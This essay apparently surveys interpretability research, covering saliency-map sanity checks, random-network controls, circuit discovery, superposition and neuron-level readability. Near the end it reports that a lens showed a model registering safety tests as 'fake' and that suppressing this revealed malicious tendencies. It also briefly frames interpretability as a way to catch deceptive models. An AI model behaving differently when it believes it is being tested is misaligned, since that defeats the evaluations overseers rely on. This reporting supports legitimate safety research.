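Amodei's essay sets a more ambitious goal, "a highly precise and accurate MRI that would fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. It compares developers to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again to see if it worked. Developers would do the same with a model that had learned to deceive people. The MRI analogy implies a diagnosis that someone could act on, rather than the discoveries implied by the microscope analogy.

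Doctors can rely on MRI because they have checked it for decades against surgery, tissue samples and what later happened to patients. They know roughly how often a scan misses a tumour, and how often a harmless spot looks like one. Nobody has a comparable set of AI models known to be deceptive for checking interpretability methods. Researchers can start by training faults into models, but faults that arise on their own may look different.

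AI Frontiers also objects that MRI can detect blood flow and show which brain areas are associated with certain tasks but can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. This describes functional MRI, the kind psychologists use. Each point in the image averages over a huge number of neurons, and the signal lags seconds behind their activity. Interpretability researchers have much better data, because they can record the exact value of every activation.

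Interpretability researchers face a problem that neuroscientists call reverse inference. Suppose a brain area becomes active whenever people are afraid. A scientist who sees it active can't conclude that someone is afraid, because it may also become active when people are surprised or trying to remember something. Similarly, a feature that is active when a model lies may also be active when it writes a crime novel, and a sharper picture wouldn't settle which of these was happening.

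Writers state the MRI analogy somewhat less cautiously as it spreads. Amodei described an MRI for AI as something researchers had been trying to create. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* says that interpretability "is the AI equivalent of an MRI". It then describes what interpretability "attempts" to provide, but a busy official could easily miss that word.

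### Saliency maps of networks that had learned nothing

Wood's trick with the prism has a close equivalent for neural networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and remade its saliency maps. The randomised network can't recognise anything, so if its map looks the same as before, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned.

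They tried this on several networks, including Inception v3, which classifies photographs. They randomised Inception in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and measured how much each map changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarser maps from a late layer, passed because their maps changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random.

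Integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the image, gave mixed results. In the table of four pixels, the random weights produce values of −1 and 3 where the trained weights produce 2 and −1. The signs are swapped, but both maps are blank where the image is black and show a bar in the middle. The same thing happened with a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The signs in the map stopped matching those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out the bird after several more stages of randomization because its outline came from the photograph.

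In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the methods that failed with an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. The methods' pictures looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's.

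*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* argues that the 2018 result depends on the images used. If a photograph contains one object, nearly any method will mark that object, whether or not the network has learned anything. The study used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation marked the right object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation is therefore probably a better method than the 2018 result suggested, though that result did show that viewers couldn't have known from a single-object photograph whether the map was any good.

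Randomising the weights has since become a routine check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers (2025)* introduces a new kind of image classifier and reports that its maps change a great deal when its weights are randomised.

### The dead salmon and the random language model

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues warned neuroscientists about false positives in brain scans by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and gave it the same instructions as human volunteers, which were to judge what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest at 8,064 points. Sixteen points passed a common threshold for statistical significance, some of them in the fish's brain. The threshold allows one false positive in a thousand, so about eight points would be expected to pass by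 chance. After the team corrected for the number of comparisons, no points were significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* takes its title from this study and argues that the same thing happens in AI research. It defines a dead salmon as a full analysis that still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

In the most thorough example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the finished models, the same models before training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They picked 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a short description of each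 feature from examples, then tried to use the description to tell which marked words in new examples had activated the feature. This is a fair test of a description, and stricter than relying on a person's feeling of recognition.

On the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. On the smallest ones the trained versions did better.

Random networks can score well because language already has structure. A language model begins by turning each fragment of text into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Random layers scramble these numbers the same way each time, so the activations are similar whenever the word "bridge" appears, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation with a control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, and the scores fell to about chance.

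Unlike the salmon, a random network does respond to its input. The salmon's active points had nothing to do with the photographs and were pure chance, so a statistical correction removed them. In a random network, "active on the word 'bridge'" may be an accurate description of a feature. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the model had learned something about bridges, and no correction for the number of comparisons will prevent that mistake.

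Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In random networks, most features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those features represented something more abstract. They also cite an earlier chess experiment in which autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

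*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same kind of control to probes. Probes trained on BERT's activations predicted whether a film review was favourable much better than guessing at every layer. But probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT also did well, and the trained model was not clearly better at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the trained model beat the random copies only in its middle layers.

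The third experiment used a probe on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model ended clearly ahead of the random ones. The model had learned some geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

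The statistics are simple. Researchers run the whole analysis on the trained network and on a number of randomised ones, then count how many of the random results are at least as good. They add one to this count and divide by the number of random networks plus one. If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, the answer is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Different controls answer different questions:

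| What researchers change | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether an untrained network would give the same result |
| All the weights except the embeddings | Whether the information was already in the words |
| The weights of one block of layers | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| The labels given to a probe, by shuffling them | Whether the probe could have fitted any labels at all |
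| The stage of training, by using an earlier copy of the model | When in training the result appeared |

Most of these take little compute, since nobody has to retrain the language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to report how much their results vary with the data and random starting points, and to say whether they are describing what a network contains or what it uses. It exempts exploratory work, which is sensible because a researcher who is only looking for ideas can tolerate a few false positives.

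### Whether brain images persuade people

In 2008 the psychologists David McCabe and Alan Castel seemed to show that brain images make bad arguments more convincing. They gave students short articles with flawed reasoning, such as a claim that watching television improves maths ability because television and maths activate the same part of the brain. Students who saw a brain image beside the article rated its reasoning slightly higher than those who saw a bar chart or no picture.

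Later studies mostly failed to find the effect. In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten attempts to replicate one of the experiments, with nearly 2,000 people, and concluded that the image had little or no influence. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah found no effect in three further experiments that year. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience in the text made explanations more convincing, but that adding brain images made no further difference.

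These results fit the political experiments, in which metaphorical ideas had larger effects than metaphorical words. People may respond to the suggestion that someone has found the mechanism, with or without a picture of it.

But the experiments don't tell us much about saliency maps, because the brain images only decorated news stories, while a saliency map is the evidence itself. In a more relevant study from 2020, Julius Adebayo and his co-authors showed people saliency maps from sound and defective classifiers and asked whether they would recommend each classifier. People mostly ignored the maps and judged by whether the labels were right. So the maps didn't unduly impress them, but didn't help them find the defects either.

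### Hacking's defence, and how sparse autoencoders measure up

Ian Hacking's essay "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981) is the best defence of trusting what an instrument shows. It argues that biologists have good reasons to believe in what they see through a microscope, and that these reasons don't depend on how convincing the image looks or even on knowing the theory of the instrument. Hacking was replying to some philosophers who held that people see only what is visible to the naked eye and infer the rest.

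One reason to trust a microscope image is that biologists can interfere with what they see. They push a fine glass needle into a cell, inject a fluid and watch the cell respond. Another is that instruments based on different physics show the same structures. Small dots in blood platelets, for example, appear in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false image. Biologists can also test a microscope on objects whose appearance they know in advance. A technician draws a grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until it is too small to see, and prints it in metal, and the microscope makes the letters visible again.

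Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. From the 1950s, biologists in many laboratories used electron microscopes and saw folded structures in bacteria, which they named mesosomes and proposed functions for. In the 1970s, researchers who froze the bacteria quickly instead of treating them with chemicals found that the mesosomes mostly disappeared, because the chemicals had produced them.

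Hacking's reasons, together with the random controls, suggest four questions to ask of any interpretability tool:

1. Does it give the right answer when people already know what is there?
2. Does its answer change when the network has learned nothing?
3. If researchers change what it shows, does the behaviour change as they predicted, and more than it would for something chosen at random?
4. Does a tool that works differently find the same thing?

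In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on features they already knew, much as the metal grid is used to test microscopes. They invented 3,200 features and mixed them into artificial activations of only 100 numbers each, with about 20 features active at a time. They then tested four autoencoder designs. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, three designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly always the common ones. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an autoencoder that reproduces activations well has not necessarily found the right features. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9%.

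The Pythia results on the second question are mixed. The score for how well descriptions predict activations often fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones, but the measure of how many words activate a feature does.

For the third question, Korznikov and colleagues tested editing. They took a model's activations for "Paris", replaced some of the feature values with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. One autoencoder design scored between 0.72 and 0.74 when fully trained, and between 0.57 and 0.62 when its directions were random and fixed throughout training. Training the directions helped, but the design achieved much of its score without it.

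Korznikov and colleagues rely more on a different comparison, in which the directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. This version scored 0.73, as good as full training, but it is a poor measure of what chance can achieve because training could still move the directions much closer to real features. The activations had 2,304 numbers each, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a similarity of around 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical. The limit allowed a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target. The fully fixed version is the better control, and trained autoencoders outperform it.

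On the fourth question, sparse autoencoders don't yet agree well with one another. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same data from a Llama model with different random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. Agreement with a probe would add a little evidence, but probes use the same activations and look for the same sort of direction, so both methods could make the same mistake, as the electron microscopists did. The model's weights are a more independent source of evidence, and the curve-detecting neurons have passed a check against them. Nobody has checked most of the millions of autoencoder features this way.

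## Circuits and the search for the place where a computation happens

When researchers check a feature against a network's weights, they are led to the circuit it belongs to. Thinking in terms of circuits shifts their question from what is in the network to where in the network something happens. In asking this, they assume that it happens in a particular place.

### What the word borrows from electronics and neuroscience

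People who call part of a neural network a circuit may assume, by analogy with electronics, that its parts are separable, its wiring is fixed, and each part has one function. In an old radio, a technician can unsolder a part and test it alone, the wires connect the same points whatever is on the air, and each part is there because a designer wanted it to do something.

A language model's weights are fixed after training, so in one sense its wiring doesn't change. But its attention heads copy information from earlier fragments of text to later ones, and which fragments a head copies from depends on the input. In that respect, the model is more like a telephone exchange than a soldered circuit board. Nobody designed its individual parts, so they may not each have a single function.

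The word also comes from neuroscience, where researchers speak of neural circuits. Sharkey and colleagues trace early work on single artificial neurons to the "neuron doctrine", the idea that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Neuroscientists have a long tradition of locating functions by studying damage. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who could say little except "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe, in a region now called Broca's area.

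Removing parts of a system to find where a computation happens sometimes reveals no specific location. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades training rats to run mazes and then removing pieces of their cortex. How badly the rats did depended more on how much he removed than on where he removed it. Richard Gregory, another psychologist, warned around 1960 that the effects of damage can mislead even in electronics. If removing a resistor makes a radio howl, it doesn't follow that the resistor's function was to prevent howling.

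### The three claims of the 2020 programme

Olah and colleagues set out the circuits programme as three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They meant these both as claims about networks and as advice on how to study them. The advice could be good even if a claim were false, since a researcher might learn a lot by treating a network as if it had parts that it doesn't strictly have.

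Olah and colleagues' evidence for the second claim included a circuit for dog heads. In one image network, some neurons detect heads facing left and others detect heads facing right. Each group inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way. The researchers were surprised to find this arrangement in the weights, because the network could have used a much cruder method, such as detecting a jumble of fur, eyes and snout.

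The evidence for the third claim is mixed. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model of the type used for language that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, by a method based on waves that its researchers understood only afterwards. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on the same task and found that modest changes to the design could produce a different method that also adds correctly. They called it the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock".

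In 2020, researchers had no agreed way to judge interpretability work. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues proposed that claims should be falsifiable, as in natural science. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. The drawback, as they admitted, is that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the whole model.

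### Finding a circuit by removing and swapping parts

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) requires a circuit to be minimal, containing only what the task needs. To find one, researchers choose a task, decide which parts of the model to consider, and test which of them the model needs for the task.

In the best-known example, from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model has 144 attention heads. Researchers can ablate each head in turn, but patching is more informative. They run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the two inputs contain different names, and copying a single head's output changes which name the model predicts, that head probably carries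 information about the names.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, some keep the model from choosing it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept about 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

Researchers decide whether 87% is enough. They also choose the test sentences, the size of the parts, and what to put in place of a part they remove. The network doesn't determine any of these choices. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders re-examined published circuits and found that the scores were sensitive to seemingly small changes in how researchers carried out the ablations. A score therefore depends on the testing procedure as well as the circuit.

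Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires it to follow the same intermediate steps. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it adds 36 and 59 would be faithful only in the first sense, because carrying gives the same sum but isn't how the model computes it.

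### Tracing features through a simplified model

Wang and colleagues could work with whole attention heads, but much of a language model's computation happens in layers of neurons. A feature there is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own rule for handling negative totals. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that circuit analysis in these layers either produces circuits too large to handle or fails to separate what a layer does on a particular input from what it does in general.

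Dunefsky and colleagues used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder is trained to approximate a layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time, so it can replace the layer.

Anthropic (2025) used the same idea to build attribution graphs, identifying features first and then the circuits through which they interact. Its researchers trained a replacement for all of a model's neuron layers, in which each feature could contribute to every later layer. For a given prompt, they kept each attention head copying from the same places as in the original model and added correction terms for the replacement's errors. With these fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them.

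The lamp network is simple enough to do this without a replacement. With both switches up, A is 2 and B is 1, and their weights to the output are 1 and −2. A therefore contributes 2 and B contributes −2, so an attribution graph would have two arrows into the output that cancel. In a large model the full graph has too many arrows to follow, so the researchers kept the strongest and grouped related features by hand under labels such as "Texas". They then tested the graph on the original model, and one test was the swap of Texas for California.

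That last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement rather than the original model. Without the correction terms, the replacement's top prediction for the next fragment matched the original's only about half the time. The researchers also reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Since they took the attention patterns as given, a graph can't explain why a head copied from "Dallas" and not from another word.

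An attribution graph covers only one prompt, whereas a radio's circuit diagram covers every station. A researcher who wants to say that the model has a circuit for state capitals must find much the same graph for prompts about different cities, such as Oakland or Miami.

### Two units that do the same work

All these methods depend on identifying which parts matter, which can be difficult even in a very small network. In one such network, two hidden units, h1 and h2, each copy the input x, and the output is max(h1, h2), the larger of the two. The table shows what happens when x = 3.

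| What the researcher does | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes h1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes h2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies 5 into h1 from another run | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Copies 1 into h1 from another run | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A researcher who removes one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, while one who looks for the smallest part that can do the whole job will find that h1 and h2 are each a complete circuit. With patching, the conclusion depends on the value copied in from the other run. A 5 makes it look as if h1 controls the output, while a 1 makes it look as if h1 does nothing. The result of ablation also depends on the replacement value. If the average input is 4 and the researcher replaces h1 with its average instead of zero, the output rises to 4.

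Every number in this network is known, but the question of where the computation happens still has no single answer. One could divide the credit equally and give each unit 1.5, but that number does not correspond to anything either unit computed.

Removing both units together does reveal the duplication, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs to try, and if the model had a third copy, the researcher would need to try triples. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little took over part of the copying. A researcher who removed heads only one at a time could have seriously underestimated how much the main ones normally do.

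### Many explanations of one lamp

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how often this happens. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, the same rule that controls the staircase lamp. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual strategies, one of which is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. For this strategy, they listed the possible sub-networks and measured each one's circuit error, the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network. Many different circuits had zero error, and several interpretations fitted the activations of a given circuit.

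The original lamp network, A − 2B, has more than one such interpretation. In one, A means "at least one switch is up", B means "both are up", and the lamp lights if A's condition holds and B's doesn't. In another, A already computes the answer, with 1 meaning "lit" and either 0 or 2 meaning "dark", and the output repeats it. Both interpretations fit all four rows of the table.

A researcher can distinguish between the two interpretations by holding B at zero while both switches are up. The lamp should then light under the first interpretation but stay dark under the second, because A is still 2. The output is 2, so the lamp lights and the second interpretation is wrong.

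This reasoning underlies the other strategy, in which researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network where it might be running. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the activations, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues found that even this demanding test didn't single out one explanation either. They tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each in several places.

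Scientists often accept several explanations of one thing because the explanations serve different purposes. Méloux and colleagues tried to rule this out by keeping the purpose and the method of simplification the same, so that the explanations competed with each other. Their networks may exaggerate the problem, however. The lamp needs only two hidden neurons, so a network with six has plenty of room for duplicates. A large model that has to do thousands of tasks with the same neurons might have less. But nobody can list all of a large model's circuits to check, and a researcher who stops after finding one good circuit won't know how many others would have scored as well.

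Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless maintain that a model has one true explanation, given by its own internal computations, and that a good explanation approximates it. This is partly right. In the network with two identical units, an explanation that had to match every activation would include both h1 and h2, which would rule out a circuit containing only one. But that explanation would be unique because it leaves nothing out. Researchers look for circuits in order to leave things out, and the disagreement returns when they have to choose what to omit.

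Several working explanations may be as good as one for someone who only wants to predict or change a model's behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues accept this view as reasonable. Many researchers make a stronger claim when they announce that they have found *the* circuit for a task.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

If a model's circuits were like the wiring of a radio, finding where a computation happens would show which part to change. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this with facts. They gave a GPT model a prompt about, for example, the Eiffel Tower, and added random noise to the numbers representing its name until the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers recovered much of the correct answer's probability, so they concluded that these layers store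 such facts. After they edited the weights there, the model wrote as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

The edit worked, but that didn't show the search had found the right place. In "Does Localization Inform Editing?" (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues ran the search for many individual facts and edited each one at various layers. For many facts, the search pointed to layers other than the ones Meng and colleagues had edited. Knowing where the search had located a fact barely improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed, once Hase and colleagues knew which layer had been edited.

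The pair of identical units helps explain this. Ablating one unit at a time makes h1 look unimportant, yet editing h1 alone can raise the output to 5. Lowering the output to 1 requires editing both units. Finding where a model computes something is therefore different from finding where someone can change it, and treating the model as a radio makes it easy to confuse the two.

In the blog post *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, independent researcher Henry (2026) looked for the layer where a concept such as negation separates most clearly from its opposite, then compared the effect of disrupting that layer with the effect of disrupting a later one, where the concept's direction has stopped changing. Disrupting the later layer had the larger effect in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. In one GPT-2 model, disrupting the clearest layer for negation left 59% of the original separation,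 while disrupting the next layer left 31%. In Google's Gemma models, however, the later layer was the better target only 44% of the time. The evidence comes from one person's work and measures damage to a representation more than changes in what the model writes. Still, in these tests, a researcher who intervened where a concept was easiest to see would often have chosen the less effective layer.

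### A chip as a test of the method

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried their field's methods on a chip that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the chip, which was used in early Apple and Atari computers, and treated three video games, including Donkey Kong, as its behaviours. They then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage.

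Removing a transistor stopped all three games in nearly half of the cases and had no effect in nearly half. The most interesting transistors were those whose removal stopped only one game. A transistor is just a switch that takes part in operations such as adding two numbers, and the games differed in which operations they needed. Someone who knew nothing about computers might have concluded instead that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

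The chip is a literal circuit, with separable parts and fixed wiring, so the experiment doesn't count against looking for parts. The mistake was naming each part after whichever behaviour stopped without it. A researcher who tests a language model on three tasks and finds an attention head that affects only one could make the same mistake. Before naming the head, the researcher would need to test many more tasks and have some idea of what the head does to its inputs.

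### Whether neurons have one job each

By 2020 researchers knew that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to trace. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are effectively 25 connections to consider, all sharing a single weight.

Olah and colleagues suggested a cause, which they called superposition. One layer of their image network had a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers thought this saved space. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish between them, and the network can represent more features than it has neurons.

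*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several features, with superposition, which is one explanation for it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network represents "car" as (1, 1) and "dog" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many neurons as features and the two directions are perpendicular. Adding a third feature would create superposition, since three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions and the features would interfere with one another.

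Superposition became the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, since researchers thought they had to untangle a network before they could study its parts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors in 2020 and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata withdrew the example of the car and the dogs because later neurons don't read that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there for later use. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that shows a network doing this.

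In many newer models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and the two signs count as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better-designed networks. For instance, the image network from 2020 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but when Cammarata retrained it with more modern design choices, at the same size and on the same data, at least 99% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

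Earlier work supports the idea that design matters. In *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, researchers changed the rule that neurons apply to their summed inputs, and people in randomised, blinded tests found a substantially larger share of the neurons interpretable. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, mixtures of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has an old design, but the study doesn't test whether a newer network would give a different result.

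The number of neurons with a single job also depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most of the apparent mixtures. The explanation is plausible, but almost any two things are related somehow, so raters should decide beforehand which relations they will accept. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages change with the thresholds.

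The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious and has better measurements. It examined one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When the researchers set the weakest 92% of the activations under study to zero for each fragment of text, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest. Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to distinguish from a real case than a near miss is. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations that another model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

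Anthropic published similar findings in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two apparently unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

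They read those contributions with the Jacobian lens, so the figure can be no more accurate than the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the averages the lens depends on, and they offer an improved version.

### Replies about texts and model sizes

Tigges and colleagues had to choose texts on which to study their neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that this choice may decide how readable a network looks. Interpretability researchers mainly want to anticipate surprising behaviour, and ordinary text may elicit little of it. The post suggests trying nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the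 model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would. The post gives a reason to run these tests but has no experiments to show how they would turn out. The worry is still reasonable, because changing the collection of sentences changed what the BERT neuron seemed to mean.

Another reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each fragment of text to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Whether larger models are getting cleaner depends on which figure matters, and for someone who wants to draw the circuit behind a single word, that is surely the number of neurons.

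The same study raises a problem for models such as the one Tigges and colleagues used, in which a component called a router sends each fragment of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. In two other models of this type, neurons looked unusually selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the fragments the router had sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering program sorted the fragments instead, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The study didn't repeat this check on Goodfire's model, where the result might differ.

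### Readable parts and separable parts

The 2026 results support part of the image. A neuron is in the network before anyone trains a tool to look for it, so two teams studying the same model start from the same list of parts, whereas the list from a sparse autoencoder depends on its training run. If short descriptions of neurons continue to predict their activations on new and stranger texts, the assumption that what researchers are looking for is already there will have much stronger support than it had with autoencoders.

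The other inferences from electronics are less well supported. Tigges and colleagues distinguish a neuron's roles by which other neurons it is working with, so its function depends partly on those neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition is probably absent from the neurons but present in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If that is right, the neurons are fairly distinct but share one crowded channel, and tracing a connection means working out which signals in that channel belong together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, adds that researchers still lack a clear definition of a circuit, and that the predictions of theories about how circuits develop in training differ greatly depending on the definition used.

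A part can also be readable even if it can't be removed or replaced separately. In the network with two identical units, h1 and h2 are both fully readable, since each equals x, but it makes no sense to ask which one produces the output. Shone and Dunlap found something similar on a larger scale. The neurons involved in recalling a fact usually stood for related concepts, so a researcher could read them, but one generally had to change many of them before the model got the fact wrong.

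## Reading a model's thoughts

A researcher who reads a neuron gets a label such as "Titanic". People who talk about reading a model's thoughts expect something closer to whole sentences. When Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026, it announced, "We can see Claude silently perform reasoning steps in its head" (Axios, *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*, 2026). *J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the AI website Hugging Face, gives "Again?" as its writer's first reaction.

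### What reading assumes beyond seeing

People who speak of reading a model's thoughts suppose that activations hold contents like sentences, each with one correct wording that a good enough tool would recover. They carry this idea over from print, where two readers who disagree about a sentence can go back and check its wording. Looking at an object is different, because the object has no wording to check. Someone who looks at a cup can call it a cup, a mug or a wedding present, and none of these is the single correct description.

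When both switches of the staircase lamp are up, the original network's activations are (2, 1). An English translation could be "both switches are up", "the lamp should be off" or "B is cancelling A". The first describes the switches, the second the output and the third the mechanism, and all three fit. The two numbers don't make any one of them the right translation. A translator of Russian poetry also has to choose between wordings, but can check them against the meaning of the Russian poem.

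A language model is a more promising case than a lamp, because it learned from text and uses its activations to choose words. Some of those activations might well correspond to words, or even to something like statements.

### Lenses that return single words

The logit lens, nostalgebraist's method for converting middle-layer activations into words, assumes that the middle layers encode information in the same way as the last one. Its output is mostly nonsense for layers that don't.

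The Jacobian lens replaces that assumption with a measurement. Suppose someone nudged the activations at a given layer very slightly. The nudge would pass through the later layers and make some words likelier, at that point in the text or further on. The researchers calculated these effects for a thousand passages and averaged them, which gave one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To use the lens on a list of activations h, they compute

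scores = W × norm(J × h)

where "norm" is a standard rescaling and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list. Because of the averaging, the list contains words that these activations tend to make the model say in general, and not just the words that happened to follow in one passage.

In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. In some safety tests, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had not shown before.

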